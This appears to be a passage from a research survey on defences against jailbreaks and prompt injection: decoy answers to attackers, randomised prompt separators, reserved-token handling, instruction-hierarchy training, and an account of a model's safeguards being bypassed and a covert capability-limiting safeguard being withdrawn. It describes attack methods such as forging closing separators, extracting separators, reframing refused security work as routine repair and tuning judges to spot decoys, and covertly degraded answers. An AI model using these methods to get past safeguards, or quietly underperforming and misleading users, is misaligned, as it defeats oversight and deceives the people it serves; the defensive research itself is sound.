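1. A language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's intent is malicious. If so, it summarises the topic in a few words.
2. A second model writes a decoy about that topic. It does not see the original request, which makes it less likely to answer the request by accident. Many decoys are meaningless strings in a code such as Base64, along with a claim that they contain the instructions.
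3. A third model judges whether the decoy looks like a harmful, detailed answer. If it isn't convinced, it explains why and the second model tries again. When the attempts run out, ProAct sends the last version.

The appendix also includes a prompt for checking whether the target model refused, but the description of the system leaves it out. How to interpret the results depends on whether ProAct acts on suspicious requests, refusals, or both.

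When Zhao and colleagues tested the decoy writer separately, an average of 91% of its decoys passed the third step's check across three judge models, usually within one to three attempts. In the full system, upgrading the writer from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5 cut the attack success rate from 35% to 19%, while upgrading either of the other two models reduced it by only two or three percentage points.

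### What ProAct achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models: Vicuna-13B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4.1-mini. They used four attack frameworks, of which PAIR, TAP and DAGR try to get the harmful answer in a single turn, while X-Teaming builds up to it over a conversation. The requests came from the benchmarks HarmBench, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench.

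The results varied widely, even on the same model. On HarmBench, ProAct cut PAIR's success rate against Qwen-7B from 57% to 1%, and TAP's from 59% to 3%. On AIR-Bench, X-Teaming's success rate against Qwen-7B fell only from 97% to 80%. Attacks spread over a conversation may hide their purpose for longer, and ProAct cannot send a decoy until it detects something wrong.

The paper's summary figures partly hide this variation. ProAct brought the success rate below 5% in 41 of 96 combinations of model, attack and benchmark, but all of them involved PAIR or TAP. Ten combinations were below 5% without ProAct. The "up to 92%" reduction in the abstract is in percentage points and comes from PAIR's attacks on Vicuna, an old and weakly protected model.

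The GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini columns of the HarmBench results also look swapped. Without ProAct, PAIR's success rate against GPT-OSS is 58% on HarmBench but at most 7% on the other benchmarks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, it is 4% on HarmBench and at least 45% on the others. If the columns are swapped, the fall from 78% to 2% that the paper highlights for GPT-OSS belongs to GPT-4.1-mini.

Zhao and colleagues also combined ProAct with three other defences: a reminder in the system prompt to respond responsibly, an input filter, and an output filter. The table shows the average success rate across the four benchmarks for GPT-4.1-mini.

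| Other defence | DAGR, without ProAct | DAGR, with ProAct | X-Teaming, without ProAct | X-Teaming, with ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 37% | 91% | 57% |
| System prompt reminder | 33% | 24% | 80% | 15% |
| Input filter | 55% | 35% | 66% | 20% |
| Output filter | 46% | 35% | 15% | 1% |

ProAct and the output filter together nearly eliminated X-Teaming's successes, although the filter alone accounted for most of the reduction. DAGR still succeeded about a third of the time.

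The input filter is ProAct's own first step, set to refuse malicious requests instead of sending decoys, so comparing it with ProAct alone shows what decoys add to the same detector. Using decoys instead of refusals reduced DAGR's success rate from 55% to 37% and X-Teaming's from 66% to 57%. The improvement against X-Teaming came entirely from HarmBench and AIR-Bench, and refusals did slightly better on the other two benchmarks. But on GPT-OSS, with all 3,817 AIR-Bench requests, X-Teaming succeeded 87% of the time against refusals and 30% against decoys. The benefit of decoys can be large, but it depends heavily on the model and the attack.

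The combined results suggest that ProAct replaces refusals. Adding a filter based on the first step cut X-Teaming's success rate from 57% to 20%, but the filter should have changed little if ProAct acted only on requests which that step flagged. Any defence that makes the model refuse more often would give a system that replaces refusals more opportunities to send decoys.

### How the tests counted success

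A decoy makes the usual way of scoring attacks unreliable, because it is designed to fool the scorer. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the attacker's judge, S_j, from the true test of harm, S_g. The defence tries to produce responses for which

S_j = 1 and S_g = 0

They also say they took the success rates from the attack frameworks' own reports, which rely on S_j. If those reports were used unchanged, every convincing decoy would raise the success rate. They must have excluded the decoys, since an appendix credits about seven in ten successful defences to decoys that ended an attack early. But they do not explain how they excluded them or whether anyone independently checked that the excluded answers were harmless.

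The remaining successes also depend on the attackers' judges, which often make mistakes. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, checked such judgements in their experiments with a similar defence. Against ordinary blocking, three attack frameworks reported 84 successes in 300 runs, but only 41 of the answers were harmful and usable. The attack success rates reported for ProAct may therefore be too high, both with and without the defence.

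The choice of judge probably favoured ProAct too. By default, ProAct refined its decoys using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the same model the attacker used to judge responses. In reply to a related concern, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how fully 100 decoys complied with the harmful request. GPT-5 gave them 4.52 out of 5, compared with 4.80 from GPT-4.1-mini, so the stronger judge was not much harder to fool, at least when it had not been told about decoys.

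*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found the same weakness in other judges. Some models respond to harmful requests with answers that only sound harmful, and these fooled every output-based detector in the study. Detectors that read the model's internal activity could identify the fake answers, catching 96% of them in tests on a model set up to produce them. Running such a detector requires access to the model's internals, so a provider can use one on its own model but a black-box attacker can't.

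### Attackers who check the answers

ProAct's experiments did not include an attacker who knew about the defence. The attack ended once the judge accepted an answer. A person who wanted usable instructions would presumably read the answer, see that it was meaningless and keep searching. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should test defences against attackers who adapt to the defence. The paper's stronger attacks bypassed defences for which researchers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

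Soosahabi and Namsani give a mathematical account of what checking costs. Suppose every prompt would produce a harmful answer unless the defence intervened. The defence misses a fraction β_D of these answers, and the attacker's judge fails to recognise a fraction β_A of the real successes. Under ordinary blocking, the chance of finding at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − β_D(1 − β_A))^N

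If β_D is 5% and β_A is 3%, the chance exceeds 99% after 100 attempts. Soosahabi and Namsani attribute this to the feedback from refusals, but the formula describes a blind search, which uses no feedback. In the model, clear refusals help only because the attacker can recognise and discard them.

With decoys, the attacker's judge also accepts a fraction γ of the fake answers. Someone who can check only K claimed successes by hand then has a chance of at most

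1 − (1 + β_D(1 − β_A) / (γ(1 − β_D)))^(−K)

however many queries they send. For the same error rates and a γ of 71%, there are about 14 decoys for each real success. The limit is about 7% if the attacker checks one answer and 29% if they check five. If they can check 50, however, it rises to 97%. Decoys thus make an attacker spend time checking answers, instead of setting a fixed ceiling on what they can achieve. An attacker looking for one universal jailbreak might well be willing to read 50 answers.

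Attackers can also use stricter judges. When Soosahabi and Namsani combined six judges and required stronger agreement, the share of decoys accepted fell from 71% to 8%, while the share of real successes missed rose from 3% to 18%. They stress that this is a trade-off for the attacker, but their figures show that the attacker gains a lot. Only about two decoys remain for each real success, and the limit for a single check rises from 7% to 35%. Missing 18% of real successes matters little to an attacker who can send more queries.

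Soosahabi and Namsani replaced blocked answers with decoys, which open cooperatively, expand a scrambled version of the request into a harmless story, and end with a follow-up question. They tested three frameworks, PAIR, GPTFuzz and AutoDAN-Turbo, against two models, using 50 requests per framework on each model. Two newer language models independently checked the claimed successes that weren't decoys, and a person settled disagreements. There were 41 genuine successes with ordinary blocking and one with decoys. GPTFuzz claimed success in 96 of its 100 runs, but only one of those claims was correct.

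They then warned PAIR's judge that the target might return cooperative but useless answers, and required an attack to succeed in two of three repeated tests. PAIR found two genuine jailbreaks in 50 attempts, compared with none for the unwarned version and five under blocking. These numbers are too small to show reliably whether decoys still reduced the success rate. But 35 of the warned judge's 37 claimed successes were decoys, so the general warning did not help it much.

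Telling attackers how to recognise decoys seems to help them more than a general warning that decoys may be present. In a neighbouring field, *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an AI hacking agent correctly identified honeypots, decoy computer systems that attract intruders, in 97% of cases when its instructions listed clues and in 19% without them. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested decoys in software code and found that they reduced the number of real vulnerabilities an agent confirmed by 37.2%, even after the researchers told it that decoys might be present. ProAct's coded strings could be easy to recognise once attackers know about them, so a provider would probably need to keep changing its decoys.

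*HoneyTrap* (2026) tries to prolong an attack by giving long, vague answers that make attackers think they are close to succeeding. These answers may still waste the time of someone who reads them. Decoys of either kind are least useful when an attacker can easily test the result. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude such cases from their analysis, giving the example of an attack meant to obtain a key. A weapon design is much harder to check than a key or code, so decoys may protect some kinds of information better than others.

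### Honest users who receive decoys

The main objection to decoys is that they mislead anyone the detector flags by mistake. A pharmacist who asks about a fatal drug interaction and gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. If they get a plausible but meaningless answer instead, they may rely on it or waste time trying to understand it. They also won't know that a safeguard intervened, so they can't appeal as a refused user could.

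Zhao and colleagues reply that ProAct's first step separates malicious from benign requests, so that ordinary users get the model's normal answer. This step considers the whole conversation and takes several votes. They also report that ProAct lowered scores by at most two percentage points on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions such as word limits and formatting rules.

IFEval is a weak test of this objection because few of its instructions look dangerous. In a separate test of 100 IFEval tasks, ProAct generated an average of 3.4 extra output tokens per task. A malicious request required about 814, so one typical decoy would have raised the average by about eight, and ProAct probably sent none. The experiment shows that ProAct rarely interferes with plainly harmless requests, but not how it handles requests from biologists or security researchers.

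Replacing blocks with decoys does not change how many honest requests the detector flags, as Soosahabi and Namsani point out, but it makes each mistake more harmful. In the earlier example of a million prompts, about ten in every 11 decoys would go to honest users. Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that they did not study these effects and that clear refusals may sometimes be necessary. They think decoys may suit systems in which software agents deal with one another, with no person to confuse.

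Decoys would also mislead safety testers, because an automated evaluation could count the harmless fakes as dangerous answers and make the model look less safe than it is. A provider could switch decoys off for approved testers, but those testers would no longer be testing the system that customers use. Hidden interventions can also reduce trust in a provider, and Anthropic has already reversed course on one hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5.

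A provider could reduce these harms by requiring more evidence before it sends a decoy. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes offering harmless bait over several turns and watching how the user responds. Someone who keeps pursuing the bait is more likely to be an attacker, although a novelist or a curious student might pursue it too. A provider could instead wait until an account has many flags. In the earlier example, about a third of the accounts that reached the threshold of 20 flags still belonged to honest specialists. Sending decoys to these accounts would be hard to justify when a human could review them first.

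## Experiments on making the prompt's structure unpredictable

A provider can also change parts of the prompt so that what an attacker learns from one request is useless for the next. Prompt injections often exploit the boundary between an application's instructions and the outside text it processes. If that boundary looks the same in every request, an attacker only has to learn it once. Researchers have tried choosing a new random boundary for each request, which makes it extremely hard to guess. However, many injections work even if the attacker can't guess the boundary, because a model may obey an instruction inside correctly marked data.

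### How attackers learn a fixed separator

A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens. An application that summarises web pages, for example, writes its instruction, then inserts the page between an opening and a closing separator. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) notes that these separators differ between models. Some software also merges a whole template, including the developer's instructions, into a single user message. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that the real instructions then carry no more authority than any false ones in the inserted text.

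The model can ignore a separator. If the outside text contains a copy of the closing separator, the model may treat whatever follows as coming from the application. An attacker can work out the separator by comparing replies to different inputs, by getting the model to repeat part of its prompt, or by reading the application's code if it is public.

Because the application builds every prompt the same way, a separator that one person learns works against all of the application's users. The attacker can experiment on their own account and then plant the text in a web page or email for other people's assistants to read. A provider that counts suspicious queries per account would see nothing unusual in the victims' accounts.

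Changing the separators helps much less against jailbreaks, because the application is supposed to treat the user's text as a request in those cases. Unpredictable separators can only stop formats that imitate the prompt's structure.

### Polymorphic Prompt Assembling

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, proposed a defence called Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA). For each request, the application takes these steps:

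1. It picks a pair of separators at random from a list and puts the user's text between them.
2. It picks a wording of the system prompt at random.
3. It writes the chosen separators into that wording, so that the system prompt tells the model where the user's text begins and ends.
4. It joins the two parts and sends them to the model.

To make the list, Wang and colleagues started with 100 separators and tested them against strong attacks. They kept the 20 that failed less than 20% of the time, then had a language model write variations on the best ones over several rounds. This produced 84 separators that each failed at most 10% of the time, with an average failure rate of at most 5%. Long separators with explicit labels for the beginning and end worked best. Emoji separators all failed at least 10% of the time, perhaps because the model treated them as decoration.

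The researchers then tested PPA on an agent that summarises text, using 1,200 known attacks of 12 kinds. They ran each attack five times on each of four models. Llama 3.3 70B was the most vulnerable, with 8.17% of attacks succeeding, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 4.28%. The rates for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 1.92% and 1.83%, so the paper's claim that PPA stops over 98% of attacks across models is true only for those two. On Llama, attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded a third of the time.

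PPA adds about 0.06 milliseconds to each request, compared with 30 to 500 milliseconds for defences that run a separate model, according to the paper. PPA also requires no retraining, so developers can use it with models they access only through a provider's interface.

The experiment does not show how much the randomness helped. Wang and colleagues did not run the same attacks on an undefended agent or on one with a fixed separator, so some of the attacks might have failed without it. They also left adaptive attacks to future work, although PPA's main purpose is to stop attackers who learn the prompt's structure from earlier replies.

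The system prompt's wording made a large difference. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best of five wordings and 95% with the worst. The main experiment used only the best wording, so it did not test the random choice in step 2. Choosing equally among all five would have given an average success rate of about 47%, so varying the wording is only worthwhile if every version is good. The 21% rate is also more than ten times the 1.83% measured with the same model and wording in the main experiment. The attacks in the wording test may have been harder to block, but the paper does not explain the difference.

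### A new separator for every request

PPA's list of separators is public, and a separator that leaks in one reply remains valid for later requests. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaced the list with a new pair of separators for each request. The program combines the time, a session identifier and a 128-bit random value, then applies SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string that looks random. It does this separately for the opening and closing separators, using a different label for each, and keeps 96 bits of each result. Someone who knows how the program works still cannot predict the separators without the random value.

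Dorzhiev and Liu compared the two versions of PPA on 16 prepared inputs, nearly all of them attacks. The table gives the attack success rates for the most informative inputs.

| Attack and model | Runs per version | Separators from the list | New separators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised, urgent instruction, Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 88% | 38% |
| Same attack, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 45% | 38% |
| Instruction that manipulates context, Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 9% | 0% |
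| Instruction split into parts, Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 87% | 13% |
| Several methods combined, Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 40% | 20% |

The fall from 88% to 38% is too large to be chance, but it probably has little to do with unpredictability. No separator leaked in those runs, and the researchers had fixed the attack text in advance, so it could not have used one. The new separators may mark the boundary more clearly because they are long and have explicit labels, the two features that worked best in Wang and colleagues' tests. Testing one fixed separator of the same form would show whether changing the separator adds any protection.

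The other results are less certain. On DeepSeek, the difference was not statistically significant. For the attacks with 30 runs, Dorzhiev and Liu give a margin of error of 9 percentage points, but their own formula gives about 17. The fall from 40% to 20% could therefore be due to chance.

The tests on leaks are more relevant to the extension's purpose. One attack got the model to reveal its separator in 47% of runs when the separator came from the list, and in none when it was new. Another attack directly asked the model to repeat the boundary, and the model did so every time in both versions. A new separator is useless to an attacker once the request is over, whereas one from the list could come up again. This gives new separators an advantage, although none of the tests had an attacker reuse a leaked separator.

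The added delay is small, but the paper reports it inconsistently. The text gives 2.7 microseconds per request, while the timings of 4.1 and 1.4 milliseconds imply 2.7 milliseconds. Either is negligible compared with a model's response time, which Dorzhiev and Liu put at over half a second.

### The chance of guessing and the chance of success

An attacker who knows a list of n separators and guesses one has a 1/n chance of being right. For a new b-bit random value, the chance is 1/2^b. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct guess always defeats the defence, and that a wrong one still succeeds with an average probability p. The total chance of success is then

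P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

The table uses p = 5%, the upper limit of the average for their 84 separators.

| Separator | Chance of a correct guess | Chance the injection succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed separator, known to the attacker | 100% | 100% |
| Random choice from a known list of 84 | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| Random choice from a known list of 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| New 96-bit value | 1 in 8 × 10²⁸ | 5.0% |

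Replacing the list of 84 separators with a new 96-bit value makes a correct guess practically impossible, but the attack's chance of success falls only from 6.1% to 5.0%. At a billion guesses a second, finding the value would take about 2.5 trillion years on average. An attacker who ignores the separator and succeeds 5% of the time needs only 14 independent attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, and 90 for a 99% chance.

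The application draws from the list again for every request, so a wrong guess does not rule anything out. Guessing from a known list of 84 takes 84 attempts on average, and 385 for a 99% chance of at least one correct guess. These figures assume one guess per request. An attacker who fits several guesses into one input would need fewer requests, so a short public list offers little protection from someone who has read it.

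Wang and colleagues' formula for an attacker who does not know the list contains a mistake. They remove the 1/n term but keep the factor (n − 1)/n, so the formula gives zero risk for an application with a single fixed separator. If the attacker cannot guess the separator, the chance of success is p.

### Why models obey text inside the boundary

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation for why p is not zero. They trained small classifiers on models' internal activity to detect which source a model attributes a passage to, such as the user or a web page. When they put text written in a user's style inside the markers for outside data, four models still represented it mostly as user text, with average scores of 76% to 88%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, none of which required the attacker to break or guess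 the boundary, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Tests of fixed separators also suggest that marking the boundary is only a partial defence. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) wrapped everything an agent read in labelled separators and tested five models on tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. The separators reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 25.7%. Instructions to resist injected commands, used without separators, reduced it to 14.3%. PPA's system prompt also tells the model to ignore instructions in the user's text, and that instruction may account for much of PPA's protection.

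Both methods made some models less useful. Gemma 3 12B's task completion rate fell by 18 percentage points with the separators and by 17 with the instructions. Two other models, however, completed more tasks with the instructions than without them.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that unpredictability itself can help. The researchers studied attacks that disguise untrusted text as trusted data, such as an email sender's name, rather than as an instruction. As a defence, they added six random characters to the labels that identify each item of data, then tested the attacks with the right characters, the wrong ones and none.

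On web pages, attacks on six models succeeded 33% to 100% of the time without the defence. With it, they succeeded 60% to 100% of the time when the attacker had the right characters, and never otherwise. Almost all of the protection in this setting therefore came from keeping the characters secret.

The results were different for JSON, a common format for structured data. The defence cut the attack success rate from 31–43% to at most 3%, but attackers with the right characters did no better than those without them. The protection must therefore have come from something else, perhaps the added instruction to trust only labels with the right ending. The method works only for data with labels, so it cannot protect ordinary prose.

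### Removing reserved tokens

A provider can use a separator that outside text cannot reproduce, instead of one that is hard to guess. Chat models usually mark the start and end of each turn with reserved tokens, single vocabulary entries set aside for that purpose. If a web page contains the characters that spell one of these markers, the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, may turn them into the reserved token. The operator can prevent this by having the tokenizer encode those characters as ordinary text.

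*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four families of openly available models. The researchers changed how the tokenizer encoded the text without changing its characters, and controlled for the extra tokens this creates. On three families, attack success fell by 39 to 66 percentage points. On Llama 3.1, for example, the success rate of one type of attack fell from 98% to 40%. On Qwen3-8B, success fell by at most 8 points, apparently because the model could recognise the false turn from its text. When the researchers suppressed that model's reasoning, the defence cut success by 50 points.

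The usual software option for this covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares as special. Many configurations omit the markers around tool output, where an agent is most likely to encounter hostile text. Zhan and colleagues found this gap in 33 of 67 distinct configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Attackers can also adapt by trying other spellings. When the researchers tested 115 to 133 alternatives per model, the best one brought the attack success rate to within 2 to 12 points of the rate on an undefended model. They used models whose internals anyone can inspect, and a black-box attacker would probably find the search harder.

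Deleting punctuation that could act as a separator impairs normal use more. Choi and colleagues found that it stopped most attacks but reduced accuracy on harmless web tasks from at least 98% to between 67% and 81%, because ordinary text needs its quotation marks and brackets.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that reserved markers are powerful because, in training, the model sees them only at genuine boundaries. The model has had no such training with a random separator, so it has to rely on the system prompt's explanation of it. Unpredictable separators may therefore have less authority over the model than familiar markers. StruQ instead trains the model to respect particular markers, but *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that it may not work on models without that training.

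### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces this method to a 2024 experiment that used three priority levels on GPT-3.5, and extends it to five levels. The method covers more than separators do. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) also counts a jailbreak as a failure of the ranking if it gets the model to break a rule from a higher-priority source.

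At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, ranked the system's instructions first, then the developer's, the user's and finally any text in tool output. They define the rule using sets of acceptable responses. If Bᵢ₋₁ is the set that higher-priority sources allow and Cᵢ is the set that the next source asks for, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

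The model follows a lower-priority instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-priority one.

To train GPT-5-Mini on this rule, Guo and colleagues had a second model search for messages that would make it fail. The second model proposed a message, tested it and revised it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. An outside attacker would run the same kind of search, but here each successful message becomes training material for the defence.

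The model's average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the failure rate fell by about two-thirds but was still almost 12%. The model's ordinary chat answers became slightly worse, beating those of OpenAI's older o1 model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models did not reliably follow the ranking. Ye and colleagues' findings may help explain why, since a model that mistakes a command on a web page for the user's words will give the command the user's priority, even if it has learned the ranking perfectly.

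## Observation of a live service: Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026

Anthropic publicly changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 twice in the model's first month. It first made a hidden safeguard visible after users objected. It then trained a stricter classifier after Amazon researchers found a way past the existing ones and the US government restricted access to the model. The episode shows how some of these defences work with paying customers, although most of the details come from Anthropic.

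### Launch and fallback notices

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner.

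Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cybersecurity check. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. In a test where Mythos 5 tried to build working exploits and nobody tried to evade the safeguards, Fable 5's checks flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. When a flag comes this late, an outsider may learn little from it about which turn caused it.

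When a classifier acted, the web, desktop and mobile apps showed users which model had taken over. Developers using the main programming interface got a labelled block by default, but could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. In either case, an outsider could tell whether a classifier had acted, which is enough feedback for an attack like UK AISI's.

The fallback rate was higher than the 5% figure in long technical tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's runs triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Some of the tasks may have involved security work, but the benchmark measures coding ability, not hacking. Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts in Anthropic's standard test of over-caution, but that test presumably does not count a request as refused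 if Opus 4.8 answers it, so it would not capture these fallbacks.

### The hidden safeguard

One safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said it would make the model less effective at such work without telling the user. The methods included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and slightly adjusting its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

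Anthropic used this safeguard to avoid speeding up other AI developers, who might build equally risky models with weaker protections. It was not aimed at people searching for jailbreaks, and it did not cover attempts to copy Fable 5, which triggered the visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that objections began within hours of the release. Critics said a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

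Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Announcing refusals openly would not have resolved his objection. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic apologised within about two days and began sending these requests visibly to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. The company now considered hiding the safeguard the wrong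 trade-off, and a spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers.

On this reasoning, a provider can hide the boundary and keep it close to what it wants to stop, or show the boundary and leave more room for error. But the episode does not show whether hiding a safeguard slows a search. The hidden version lasted only a couple of days, and neither the system card nor the apology reports results of attempts to evade it.

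Hiding the safeguard would have slowed probing but not prevented it, because someone could in principle still have detected the safeguard by measuring the quality of the answers. Suppose it cut the share of coding tasks the model got right from 80% to 60%. By Wald's limit, someone who knew both rates and accepted a 1% error rate would need at least 43 to 49 tasks on average to tell whether the safeguard was active. With a fallback notice, they would need only one task.

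The dispute is better evidence about trust. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in its system card, but users could not tell whether a given poor answer was deliberate. They could therefore suspect many answers outside the 0.03% of traffic that the safeguard affected. Decoys would raise the same problem if a provider announced using them.

### The suspension

On the evening of 11 June, while Anthropic was dealing with these complaints, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*. He told them that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration on 11 and 12 June.

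Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive a technology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered both models and all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

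Willison recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 pm Eastern, just over four and a half hours after the directive arrived. The error message said Fable 5 was unavailable and recommended Opus 4.8, so users could easily tell it from a safety refusal.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. AI Central calls it the first aimed at a specific AI model.

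The government's account comes mainly from officials speaking to the press. Financial Express's *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* summarises several press reports. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that they had tried for nearly 24 hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it, with no earlier warning of a national security threat.

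Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. That would have made the matter more urgent than a researcher's demonstration, but it was unclear what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether that request prompted the researchers' tests.

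Both companies have financial interests that could bias their accounts. Amazon has invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, but it also sells competing models. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public shortly before the launch, which gave it another reason to play down the problem.

On 26 June, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a group of US organisations. It presumably approved this version first because it knew who would be using it. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

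### How serious the bypass was

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, says she is the only outside expert to have read the researchers' report. In her account in Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, the model refused to review some code for security problems but did similar work when the researchers presented the task as an ordinary repair.

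The researchers learned from the refusal that one description of the task did not work, and they tried another. Techzine does not give the number of attempts, but it describes nothing like UK AISI's long search for a universal jailbreak. This bypass only had to get a borderline request accepted.

Moussouris argues that it was not a jailbreak, because defenders find, fix and test vulnerabilities every day. She and more than a hundred other security experts asked the government to reverse the restrictions. She also warned that the restrictions would hurt defenders more than attackers, since they did not apply to open or Chinese models.

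Anthropic agrees that the finding was narrow. It reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it names, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are accurate, the answers gave an attacker almost nothing that was not already available.

They are weaker evidence about the technique, because vulnerabilities that less capable models can find do not show whether it would have worked on ones that only Fable 5 can find. Settling that would require testing the technique on harder targets.

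The exploit code is also hard to dismiss as routine, because Anthropic's later post on its cybersecurity safeguards lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it intends to block. The post puts finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find in a lower-risk category. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the vulnerabilities. Code that confirms a flaw can serve a defender or an attacker, so the disagreement is partly about where defensive testing ends.

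UK AISI had already got further, according to its interim finding, which Anthropic published in the system card on the day of the launch. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an attack that the model carried out as an agent, but it did not work reliably for a complete attack.

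The Amazon finding therefore seems to have been the milder of two known bypasses, and its severity alone does not explain the government's response. Officials may have had other evidence, such as the suspected Chinese use. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's finding, unless Anthropic defined harm narrowly.

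### The new classifier

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too general to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but its summary of their view includes no test results.

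The 99% figure applies to one known technique. If 1% of attempts got through at random, someone repeating the technique would need about 100 attempts on average, which would raise enough flags to be noticed. But an attacker could look for a new wording instead, and the figure does not show how well the classifier would handle one.

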